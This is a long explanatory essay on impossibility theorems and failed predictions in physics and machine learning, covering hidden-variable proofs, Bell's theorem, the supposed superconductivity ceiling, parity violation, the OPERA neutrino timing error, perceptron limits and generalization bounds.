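Within seven years, three groups had merged the two kinds of symmetry: Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in 1971, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in 1972, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino in 1974. None of them was trying to get round the theorem, and none of their first papers mentioned it. They had dropped a premise that was not among the five. Coleman and Mandula took for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, whose rules involve only differences such as AB − BA. The new symmetries, now called supersymmetries, form a graded Lie algebra, which uses the sum AB + BA for some pairs of transformations. Every Lie algebra is a special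 case of a graded one, and mathematicians had been writing about graded Lie algebras since the mid-1950s, more than ten years before Coleman and Mandula published their proof.

Physicists have observed quasicrystals but not supersymmetry, which implies that each known type of particle has a partner with a different spin. No experiment has found such a partner. The three groups therefore refuted the claim that no consistent theory can merge the two kinds of symmetry, but they did not show that nature merges them.

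### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about a particle that, in the simplest version, determine the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no such theory can agree with quantum mechanics.

In quantum mechanics, if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even when the two cannot be measured together. One of von Neumann's assumptions was that this also holds for hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state, a quantity's average is just its value, so the values themselves must add up.

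Measuring an electron's spin along the x-axis or the y-axis always gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. The sum of these two quantities is also measurable, and its possible results in quantum mechanics are +√2 and −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can add up only to 2, 0 or −2, so no state has fixed values for all three quantities that add up as von Neumann required.

The physicist John Bell explained in 1966 why this does not exclude hidden variables. To measure the sum, an experimenter has to turn the apparatus to a third direction, halfway between the other two. The result need not equal the sum of the results that the other two measurements would have given. Only the averages have to add up, and a hidden-variable theory can make them do so over many particles even if the values for each particle do not.

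The philosopher Grete Hermann had made much the same criticism in 1935, writing that von Neumann's assumptions already contained his conclusion, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, in which particles have definite positions and a wave guides them. It matches the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. Yet Dardashti quotes two physicists who still described von Neumann's proof as a "rather decisive answer" in 1963.

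Bell later called the proof silly. In 2010 the philosopher Jeffrey Bub defended it, arguing that Bell had misread von Neumann's aim. On Bub's reading, von Neumann showed only that hidden variables cannot supply values for physical quantities as quantum mechanics defines them. Bohm's theory is consistent with that result because most measurements in it do not reveal a value that the particle had beforehand. Bub may well be right about von Neumann, but that would not justify ruling out hidden variables altogether, as physicists did for thirty years on the strength of his proof. Both sides accept the mathematics and the existence of Bohm's theory.

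Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, extends Bell's criticism to several later proofs against hidden variables. Each proof imposes a condition that a hidden-variable theory need not meet, and Bohm's theory violates all these conditions.

### Bell's theorem

In 1964, Bell proved an impossibility theorem of his own, which has held up much better. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) presents it in a form that four other physicists published in 1969. A source sends one particle each to Alice and Bob, who are far apart. Each of them chooses one of two measurements, and the result is +1 or −1.

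Locality, the first assumption, means that given the hidden variables the particles carry from the source, Alice's result does not depend on what Bob chooses or finds, and vice versa. Freedom of choice, the second, means that their choices are independent of those hidden variables.

Suppose first that the hidden variables fix every result. Let a₀ and a₁ be the results Alice would get from her two measurements, and b₀ and b₁ the results Bob would get from his. Consider

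a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Bob's two results are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs of particles cannot exceed 2. The limit is the same if the hidden variables fix only probabilities, because the predictions of such a theory are averages over cases in which the results are fixed.

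For a suitable pair of particles and suitable measurement directions, quantum mechanics predicts 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments have violated the limit for decades. Recent tests closed the main loopholes, such as the possibility that one side could signal to the other in time or that the detectors caught an unrepresentative sample. Del Santo and Gisin conclude that local hidden variables are excluded "beyond any reasonable doubt", and that any future theory will have to accept this.

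Bell avoided the weaknesses of von Neumann's proof. His derivation uses no quantum mathematics, so his limit applies to theories that nobody has written down yet. A measurement contradicts the assumptions behind that limit, so his result would stand even if quantum mechanics turned out to be false.

Dardashti's scheme still applies, because a physicist can choose which assumption to give up. Bohm gave up locality, since in his theory a measurement on one particle can instantly affect a distant one. Others give up freedom of choice and suppose that something in the past arranged both the particles and the experimenters' decisions. Bell therefore excluded only local hidden variables, and only if the experimenters' choices are free, whereas people had credited von Neumann with excluding all hidden variables.

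Whether a no-go result applies also depends on the goal. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, asks whether a classical machine could reproduce the quantum results. In one famous experiment on three particles, local theories fail without any appeal to statistics, and many physicists consider it a stronger refutation than Bell's. But a classical machine can reproduce those results if one of its parts can send another a single bit. This would not work as a theory of particles that are far apart, since the message would have to travel faster than light, but it is acceptable inside a computer. Cuffaro adds that some other quantum statistics are beyond any classical machine we could plausibly build.

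Later theorems have narrowed the remaining options. Nicolas Gisin argued in 2011 that a deterministic theory like Bohm's cannot treat all observers alike, as relativity requires. Observers who move differently can disagree about whether Alice or Bob measured first, and the first result cannot depend on the other person's later choice of measurement. If the results are the same for all observers, neither result depends on the other person's choice, so the theory is local and Bell's theorem excludes it. Laudisa objects that this argument assumes locality from the start. Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, replies that Gisin assumes only that a result cannot depend on a choice nobody has made yet. Oldofredi's argument is stronger, but Gisin's theorem implies that Bohm's theory needs a privileged frame of reference to determine which measurement came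 first, not that the theory is false.

Dardashti calls impossibility theorems, at least at first, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes". He supports this with a series of theorems that physicists got round, in one case by adding an extra dimension, much as in the mathematics of quasicrystals. But he chose these cases to illustrate his point and does not count the theorems that nobody has got round, so his examples cannot show how often such theorems mislead. Bell's theorem is the hardest case for his view, because it did give physicists good reason to stop looking for local hidden variables. The crystallographic restriction is just as good a reason not to look for a periodic crystal with five-fold symmetry.

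Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, accept that Bell's theorem closes off a line of research, but they think it misleads people about impossibility theorems in general. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination of assumptions fails, and it is often easy to change one of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no voting procedure for three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions if voters may rank the options in any order. When the options have a natural order, such as from least to most logging in a forest, and people's preferences follow it, majority voting can meet the other conditions.

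Dardashti's "at first" allows for this difference, because on his account a theorem becomes a stronger reason to give up the goal as people try and fail to replace its other parts. People have been trying to do this with Bell's theorem for sixty years. Physicists have weakened the assumption of free choice almost to nothing and still derived a limit that quantum mechanics violates, and experimenters have closed one loophole after another in the tests. Hardly anyone made such an effort with von Neumann's theorem in the twenty years before Bohm's theory, although Hermann had already pointed out which assumption to examine.

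## Telling a failed approximation from a failed law or a failed measurement

Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a correct theorem has to reject one of its premises. Most predictions that something can't happen rest on weaker grounds, such as an approximate calculation or a law that nobody has tested in every setting. An observation that contradicts such a prediction may also be mistaken. Physicists needed different kinds of evidence to trace a false limit on superconductors to an approximation, the unexpected behaviour of radioactive cobalt to a failed law, and neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light to a badly connected cable.

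### The supposed ceiling on superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a transition temperature, Tc. Mercury, the first known superconductor, has a Tc of about 4 K, or 4 degrees above absolute zero. Wong-Ng writes in *Superconductors* that the highest known Tc had reached only 23 K by 1973 and stayed there until 1986, and that theorists predicted a ceiling of 40 K.

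The ceiling came from the theory of how electrons pair. Electrons repel each other, but in a metal they move through a lattice of positive ions, and a passing electron pulls the nearest ions slightly towards its path. The ions are thousands of times heavier than the electron and respond slowly, so they are still bunched together after it has gone, and their positive charge attracts a second electron. Physicists describe this as pairing by the exchange of phonons, which are quanta of lattice vibration. Below Tc the paired electrons share a single quantum state, which ordinary collisions cannot disrupt, and the resistance vanishes.

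The full theory of this process, named after Gerasim Eliashberg, has equations that usually require a computer. In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Labs solved them for a lattice that vibrates like niobium's, and fitted a formula to the results:

Tc = (Θ/1.45) exp{−1.04(1 + λ) / [λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ)]}

Here Θ, the Debye temperature, measures how fast the lattice can vibrate, λ is the strength of electron-phonon coupling, and μ* is what remains of the electrons' repulsion, typically 0.1 to 0.15 in metals. People had good reason to trust the formula, because *McMillan's equation and the Tc of superconductors* (1972) compared it with the available measurements and found it quite accurate for every material, provided the average phonon energy was defined in a particular way.

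McMillan then looked for the highest Tc the formula allows. The coupling that pairs electrons also softens the lattice, so stronger coupling means slower vibrations. He found that within a family of similar materials, λ times the square of the vibration frequency stays roughly constant, which makes Θ proportional to 1/√λ. If we leave out μ*, Tc is proportional to

λ^(−1/2) exp(−1.04/λ)

which is greatest when λ is about 2. With μ* at 0.13 the maximum moves to about 2.8, the value McMillan used. Lead becomes superconducting at 7.2 K, and physicists then put its λ at 1.3. Raising λ to 2.8 makes the exponential in the formula 1.88 times as large but cuts Θ to 68 per cent of its value, and 7.2 × 1.88 × 0.68 is about 9.2 K.

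That was McMillan's maximum for the lead family. He gave 22 K for materials like niobium, 28 K for those like niobium–tin and 40 K for those like vanadium–silicon. Zheng and Zheng (2020) point out in *Notes on superconducting hydrides* that none of these was a limit on superconductors in general. McMillan invited people to misread them that way by writing in his abstract that one could predict a maximum transition temperature, without mentioning families.

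Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson gave three further arguments for a limit in 1972. *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*, which Cohen wrote decades later with Jonathan Moussa, explains them. The first applied McMillan's formula at any coupling strength. The formula levels off as λ grows, so Tc can never exceed a fixed fraction of the phonon energy. The second concerned the dielectric function, which describes how a material responds to an electric charge. Cohen and Anderson considered whether this function must be positive in a stable material, which would limit Tc to about 10 K. They rejected this figure in the same 1972 paper because it ignored how charge varies within a crystal, and concluded instead that very strong coupling tends to turn a metal into an insulator with covalent bonds. The third argument was that the lattice may soften until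 it becomes unstable before Tc reaches its maximum.

*Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* notes that Cohen and Anderson expected most materials to become insulators in this way but did not rule out exceptions. They also did not say how high Tc could go once the variation of charge was included. Neither paper set a ceiling of a few tens of kelvin for every material, but physicists came to believe in one. Sadovskii (2021), in *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature*, gives the traditional figure as 30 to 40 K.

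### Finding the mistake without a counterexample

Theorists found flaws in the ceiling well before anyone broke it. In 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes solved the full equations for strong coupling. *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* gives their result for very large λ, with μ* at 0.1:

Tc ≈ 0.15 √(λ⟨ω²⟩)

where ⟨ω²⟩ is an average of the squared phonon frequency, in units that make the result a temperature. At a fixed frequency, Tc keeps rising as the coupling grows, while McMillan's formula levels off. Allen and Dynes called his limit at λ = 2 "spurious". They also measured an amorphous alloy with strong coupling, and its properties disagreed seriously with McMillan's formula but agreed with their corrected one.

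The stability argument failed too. Dolgov and Maksimov (1982), in *Transition temperature of strong-coupling superconductors*, showed that a negative static dielectric function is possible. Cohen accepts this in his paper with Moussa, which explains that stability requires a positive value only at long wavelengths. The general 40 K ceiling had therefore lost its justification by 1982, when all known superconductors still had transition temperatures below 25 K.

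Correcting the formula does not raise the limit much for a given family, however. On Moussa and Cohen's fit to the full theory, softening lead as far as possible would bring it to roughly 12 K instead of McMillan's 9.2. The larger mistake was to assume that future superconductors would resemble those already known. Moussa and Cohen show why this matters. If Ω is the frequency at which the lattice would vibrate without the softening, and ω the frequency after it, then approximately

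λ ∝ (Ω² − ω²)/ω²

At strong coupling, Tc is proportional to √λ ω, and so to √(Ω² − ω²). Because ω cannot fall below zero, Tc has an upper limit proportional to Ω, which varies from one material to another. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) puts the limit at about 25 K for the A15 compounds, the family that includes niobium–tin and vanadium–silicon and contained the best superconductors of 1972. The limit is much higher for materials with stiff covalent bonds.

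Even McMillan's original formula allows temperatures far above 40 K. At λ = 2, it gives a Tc of about a ninth of Θ, so a material with a Θ of 1,800 K would superconduct at 200 K. The best superconductors of his day had a Θ of a few hundred kelvin. Zheng and Zheng are right that McMillan never claimed a universal ceiling. Their claim that he stayed within his formula's valid range is weaker, because he calculated his maxima at λ = 2.8, and Allen and Dynes found the formula accurate only up to 1.5.

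### Two ways past 40 K

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found signs of superconductivity above 30 K in a copper oxide. The next year Ching-Wu Chu and colleagues observed superconductivity at 93 K in another copper oxide, refuting the claim that nothing superconducts above 40 K.

This did not show that anyone had miscalculated what phonons can do. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, class the copper oxides as unconventional superconductors. Most physicists think something other than phonons pairs the electrons in these materials, though they disagree about what. The general claim had also assumed that only phonons could pair electrons, much as the calculation about cold formaldehyde assumed that molecules need heat to react. Someone who believed in the ceiling could drop that assumption and still hold that no superconductor that relies on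 phonons would exceed 40 K.

Mikhail Eremets and colleagues refuted this narrower claim in 2015 by showing that hydrogen sulfide, compressed to more than a million atmospheres, superconducts at 203 K, five times the supposed ceiling. When they replaced the hydrogen with deuterium, which is chemically almost identical but twice as heavy, Tc fell, as it should if lattice vibrations pair the electrons, since heavier atoms vibrate more slowly. Sadovskii reports that calculations soon confirmed that strong but otherwise ordinary coupling to phonons accounts for the result, so the theory behind the supposed ceiling also explained the superconductor that exceeded it.

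The theory also led experimenters to new materials, which makes this a progressive repair in Lakatos's sense. Song and colleagues recount that theorists proposed a calcium hydride in 2012, in which a cage of hydrogen surrounds each calcium atom, and that experimenters confirmed a decade later that it superconducts above 200 K. A related compound, lanthanum hydride, superconducts at 250 K under a pressure of about 180 gigapascals, or 1.8 million atmospheres.

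Song and colleagues claim the highest superconducting temperature so far. He, Zhao and colleagues had predicted, in *Predicted hot superconductivity in LaSc2H24 under pressure*, that a hydride of lanthanum and scandium would have a Tc of 296 K at 250 gigapascals. Song's group reports 298 K, or 25 °C, at 260 gigapascals. The resistance fell to zero in two of their samples, and in one a magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered Tc by about 11 degrees, as expected of a superconductor. But the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for the group to measure whether they expelled a magnetic field, the other standard test.

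Dumé (2025), in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*, reported the result as a claim. Semenok, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Superconductivity in P6/mmm-LaSc2H24 and its Experimental Reproducibility*, found that with one method of calculating the coupling, the calculated Tc depends strongly on a smoothing parameter that the theorist chooses arbitrarily. The close agreement between 296 and 298 K is therefore less impressive than it looks, and another group needs to confirm the record. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, still names lanthanum hydride as the warmest superconductor, at about 260 K and 190 gigapascals.

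The record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure is 151 K, up from 133 K, which had stood since 1993. *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure*, in SciTechDaily, describes how Chu, Liangzi Deng and colleagues at the University of Houston reached it by compressing a material, cooling it and then releasing the pressure quickly enough to preserve the change. Theorists are still looking for a limit on phonon-driven superconductivity. *Very strong coupling limit of Eliashberg-McMillan theory and the upper limit* (Sadovskii, 2025) proposes one that depends only on fundamental constants.

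### A law nobody had tested

The superconducting ceiling depended on a long calculation that theorists could check for mistakes. Mirror symmetry, or the conservation of parity, was a law that ruled out certain results almost by itself. It states that if a process can happen, its mirror image can happen too, and equally often. According to NIST, a process with a definite handedness would violate it. APS's *October 1956* (2022) reports that physicists believed all the known forces conserved parity, including the weak interaction, which causes a nucleus to emit an electron in beta decay.

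Then two short-lived particles, theta and tau, were found to have nearly identical masses and lifetimes. They looked like the same particle, except that theta decayed into two pions and tau into three. Parity is a number, +1 or −1, that describes how a state changes under mirror reflection. A pion has parity −1, and analysis of the decays gave a parity of +1 for the two-pion state and −1 for the three-pion state. If the weak interaction conserves parity, theta and tau must be different particles.

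Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, considered the possibility that there was one particle whose decay violated parity, and checked whether any existing experiment had ruled this out. The evidence for parity conservation was excellent for the electromagnetic and strong forces. For example, a slight separation of positive and negative charge along a neutron's spin would violate mirror symmetry, and careful measurements had found none. But Lee and Yang calculated that even these measurements could not have detected a violation caused by weak interactions, because those interactions are so feeble.

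Lee and Yang expected the many experiments on beta decay to settle whether weak interactions conserve parity, but found that none of them did. The interaction could have a part that respects mirror symmetry, with strength C, and a part that violates it, with strength C′. In every quantity that experimenters had measured, C and C′ contributed separately, through their squares, so the results could not show how much of each was present. The product CC′ appears only in a quantity that changes sign in a mirror, such as the component of an electron's velocity along the spin of the nucleus it came from, and nobody had measured such a quantity. Lee and Yang concluded that parity conservation in weak interactions was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

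Physicists who trusted the law had therefore tested it for some forces and assumed it held for another. Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe "that the Lord is a weak left-hander". According to APS, the first results that proved him wrong arrived two days later, and he wrote again to ask how certain the news was.

### Wu's cobalt

Lee and Yang proposed lining up the spins of radioactive nuclei and counting the electrons that came out at each angle φ from the spin. The number in a given direction should be proportional to

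1 + α cos φ

and mirror symmetry requires α to be zero. To see why, imagine a nucleus spinning about a vertical axis above a mirror that lies flat on the floor. Its reflection spins the same way round, but an electron that leaves downwards appears in the mirror to leave upwards. If the nucleus emits more electrons downwards than upwards, the mirror shows a nucleus with the same spin that does the opposite. Mirror symmetry says that both kinds of behaviour are equally common, so nuclei with the same spin cannot favour either direction.

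Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University carried out the test with four physicists at the National Bureau of Standards. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) describes how they grew a layer of cobalt-60 about a twentieth of a millimetre thick on a crystal and cooled it nearly to absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the nuclei. They put an electron counter about 2 centimetres above the cobalt and compared the counts when the field pointed up with those when it pointed down. Two other counters recorded gamma rays, whose directions showed how well the nuclei were aligned.

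The electrons favoured the direction opposite to the nuclear spin. The effect was large, and Wu and colleagues estimated that the asymmetry was at least about 0.7 for perfectly aligned nuclei. As the crystal warmed up over about six minutes, the nuclei lost their alignment and the electron count became the same whichever way the field pointed.

### Why no other assumption could take the blame

A defender of parity had very few other assumptions to blame, because deriving α = 0 from mirror symmetry does not require knowing what forces act inside the nucleus, how strong they are or what other particles the decay produces. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, an unseen planet could save Newton's law because the planet's gravity obeyed that law. An unknown process inside the cobalt nucleus could not save mirror symmetry in the same way, because a process that obeyed the symmetry could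 not make the electrons favour one direction, and a process that violated it would mean the law was false anyway.

This left only faults in the apparatus, and Wu's group had checked for them. Magnetism left over from the cooling might have deflected the electrons, but reversing the cooling field did not reverse the asymmetry. The crystal might have distorted the magnetic field, so they dried a drop of cobalt solution on a plastic disc and fixed it in the same housing, where its nuclei would not get cold enough to line up. The large asymmetry disappeared. They also left cobalt on the surface of the crystal without aligning it, in case magnetism inside the crystal was bending the electrons' paths, and found no asymmetry. These tests made the failed prediction count heavily against the law, as the probability calculation for well-checked assumptions implies.

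Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich also found the effect in a different reaction. They had heard about Wu's preliminary results before they began, but they used a particle accelerator instead of extremely cold cobalt. They stopped muons, heavy relatives of the electron, in a block of carbon, turned the muons' spins with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons from their decay. If parity had held, turning the spins would not have changed the count. The count changed by the amount expected if α was about −1/3. The journal received both reports on the same day, 15 January 1957.

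Lee and Yang had suggested a way to keep a broader symmetry. There might be two kinds of proton, one left-handed and one right-handed, with nearly all the protons in our laboratories of one kind. Matter of the other kind would supply the missing mirror images. But this would be a new law about matter that nobody had observed, and ordinary cobalt would still emit its electrons unevenly. Physicists next hoped that nature would stay the same if one both reflected a process and replaced its particles with antiparticles. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and colleagues found that the decay of another particle, the neutral kaon, violated this combined symmetry too.

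### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos seemed to be moving faster than light by about 25 parts in a million. The discrepancy was six times the stated uncertainty, which made a chance fluctuation very unlikely.

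OPERA's measurements implied that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Special relativity forbids this almost as directly as mirror symmetry forbade Wu's result. The only other premises needed are the distance, the departure time and the arrival time. No approximation could explain the conflict, so either the law was wrong or someone had measured one of these quantities incorrectly. The OPERA physicists declined to interpret the result and asked others to look for a mistake.

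Earlier evidence suggested that the law had not failed. In 1987 detectors picked up neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before astronomers saw its light. If those neutrinos had travelled at the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This evidence was not conclusive, because the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, and the speed might have depended on energy.

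That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which made it easier to tell when each neutrino had set off. The OPERA physicists again found that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the original, longer pulses, but not a fault in the detector's timing, because the second run used the same timing system.

The main fault was a loose fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal from a satellite receiver to OPERA's main clock. The signal arrived late, which made the neutrinos appear about 73 nanoseconds early. A clock in the detector's electronics also ran slightly fast, which partly hid the error. Physicists confirmed the timing fault by comparing OPERA with LVD, another detector in the same underground laboratory, using cosmic-ray muons that occasionally pass through both. The comparison showed that OPERA's timing had shifted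 in 2008 by about the amount the loose cable would explain, and had later shifted back.

After the correction, the published version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) uses 15,223 neutrino events and finds an arrival time consistent with the speed of light. The OPERA physicists had improved their timing system by May 2012, when CERN provided another special beam. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives the remaining difference as 0.6 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 3 nanoseconds. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) reports that other experiments at Gran Sasso obtained similar results with the same beam.

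The uncertainty that OPERA quoted for its neutrino speed measurement in 2011 covered only the errors the group had thought of. It did not include the badly connected cable, which they would have fixed if they had known about it. Collecting more neutrinos would have made the result more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. Another detector with its own clock could expose the error.

### Signs of where the fault lies

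None of the signs in the table below is decisive alone. Mercury's orbit departed from the result of a long calculation with many assumptions, yet the law was still at fault. But the first sign narrows the search for the error. If a prohibition follows almost directly from a law, its failure means that either the law or the observation is wrong, and experiments with different equipment can usually decide between them. If it depends on a long calculation, theorists can begin by checking the calculation, as Allen and Dynes did eleven years before the discovery of the copper-oxide superconductors. Anyone can look for the first two signs before a prohibition fails, but the last two appear only afterwards.

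| Sign | An approximation or assumption failed | The law failed | The measurement failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How directly does the law entail the prohibition? | Through a long calculation or an extrapolation from known cases | Almost directly | Often almost directly |
| Did anyone check the assumptions independently? | No, or only for familiar cases | Yes, and they held | Not the one about the faulty instrument |
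| Does the repair predict anything new? | Yes, under the same law, as with the hydrides | Yes, under a new law, as with the muons | Only that the effect will vanish once the instrument works |
| Do other groups see the effect? | Yes | Yes, by different methods | No |

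## Theorems about learning and the success of neural networks

A physical law can turn out to be false, as parity conservation did. Theorists of machine learning base their claims about what machines cannot do on mathematical theorems, which no experiment can refute. If a machine does what a theorem seemed to rule out, and the proof is sound, people misread the theorem or applied it to the wrong machine. This has happened with theorems about what a single artificial neuron can compute, when a network merely memorises its examples, and whether anyone can learn a grammar from sentences alone.

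### Exclusive-or

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. In one of the oldest designs, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed learning machines of this kind, called perceptrons. A perceptron adjusts its weights after each wrong answer, and a theorem guarantees that it will eventually find correct weights if any exist.

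Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked for which tasks correct weights exist. The simplest task without them is exclusive-or, in which the unit must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the four possible pairs of inputs impose four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0: w₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

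Most of the book concerns pictures. Its perceptrons have a first stage of fixed detectors, each covering part of the picture, and a threshold unit that takes a weighted sum of their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that if each detector covers only a small area, no such machine can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. They used four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is disconnected, and changing either its left end or its right end makes it connected. Each change must therefore raise the weighted sum above the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes raises the sum by both amounts, and the machine again classifies the figure as connected. But the figure with both changes is disconnected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as inputs.

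Both proofs depend on which inputs each detector receives. Exclusive-or becomes easy with one more detector, which responds only when both inputs are 1. If it has a weight of −2 and each input has a weight of 1, the sums for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of ½ separates them. Connectedness requires detectors with far more inputs. Minsky and Papert showed that on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, some detectors must each receive input from many hundreds of squares.

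The extra detector for exclusive-or can itself be a threshold unit, so a network with two layers of units can compute what one unit cannot. Minsky and Papert knew this and discussed machines whose detectors were threshold units. Their doubt was about learning. Rosenblatt's procedure adjusted only the final weights, and nobody had a method with a comparable guarantee for training the earlier layers. Near the end of the book they gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and said researchers should find out whether this judgment was right.

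O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was wrong, but Minsky and Papert had labelled it an intuition and invited others to disprove it. Many readers did not distinguish it from the theorems. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that people took the book as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He accepted part of the blame, admitting that there had been some hostility behind the research and that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer machines were the heart of the field. But more than half of the book was about things that perceptrons can do.

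In the 1980s researchers found a practical way to train the earlier layers. They replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the output. Calculus can then be used to find which way to move each weight in every layer to reduce the error. This method is called backpropagation, and nearly all neural networks now learn by some version of it. Papert describes a small network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 repetitions, each with one of the four pairs of inputs. He was not sure whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly, and he still thought the claims for the new networks were seriously exaggerated.

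Minsky and Papert had suggested that "some powerful convergence theorem" might rescue layered networks. Backpropagation was introduced without such a theorem. It is not guaranteed in general to find the best weights, but it finds good ones on many useful tasks. The lack of a proof that training would succeed was therefore weak evidence that it would fail.

The theorems are still true, and theorists have since proved similar limits on what a trained transformer, the network design behind most language models, can compute. Papert also drew a lesson about intuition. Even after he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years, it sometimes took them years more to prove or refute a single hunch about what these very simple machines could do.

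### More parameters than examples

A network that can represent the answer to a task, and can find it by training, may still fail on new cases. It might simply memorise its training examples. Learning theorists have a standard formula for how badly this can turn out. Let H be the set of all the functions that a learner might choose, |H| their number, and m the number of training examples. The training error is the proportion of those examples that the chosen function gets wrong, and the test error is the proportion it would get wrong among new examples from the same source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

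test error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone looks at the data. The chance that its training error is more than ε below its test error is at most exp(−2mε²). But the learner chooses its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every function in H. The chance that at least one of them has such a gap of more than ε is at most |H| exp(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the added term.

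Suppose a network has one million parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights), each stored in 32 bits. It can be in 2^32,000,000 different states, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples, the added term is √(22,000,000/100,000), or about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula allows every possible result. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples.

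Many people nevertheless expected such a network to do badly on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". The warning reflected practical experience, since a high-degree polynomial forced through a few noisy points often swings wildly between them. But the formula didn't support it. The formula sets only a maximum for the test error, and a maximum of 15 is compatible with any test error, including zero, whereas Kelvin's maximum for the age of the Earth excluded the true age.

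In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on a standard collection of photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned all the labels. The same kind of network, trained on the correct labels, classified new photographs well. Any measure that depends only on which functions a network could represent has the same value in both cases, so a theory based on such a measure cannot explain why one network generalises and the other does not. One popular measure, Rademacher complexity, is defined by how well a set of functions can fit random labels, so it was close to its maximum for these networks.

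A second surprise concerned model size. According to the textbooks, as a model gains parameters its test error first falls, because it captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit the noise. But once a model has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, adding more can make the test error fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this in 2019 and called it double descent. Wilson points out that Manfred Opper and colleagues had described it thirty years earlier.

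#### Was the theory inadequate?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the problem was the second step of the proof, which requires training error and test error to be close for every function at once, a condition called uniform convergence. By 2019, theorists had derived many refined formulas from this condition, replacing the number of functions with measurements of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter tested some of these formulas on networks that learned to read handwritten digits. When they increased the number of examples tenfold, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the theoretical maximum rose by a factor of nearly 5. The mismatch was less severe when the network processed more examples between weight updates.

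They then built cases in which no version of the method could work. In one, the data were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and a network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It learned to classify new points well. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match. The altered set had the same distribution as a fresh sample, but the network misclassified every point. Because such sets are as probable as any others, uniform convergence must allow for them, and so it cannot guarantee an error much below 1. They proved this for a simpler classifier, even when they counted only the functions that training produces, all of which had tiny test errors. They added that their result might not hold for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights.

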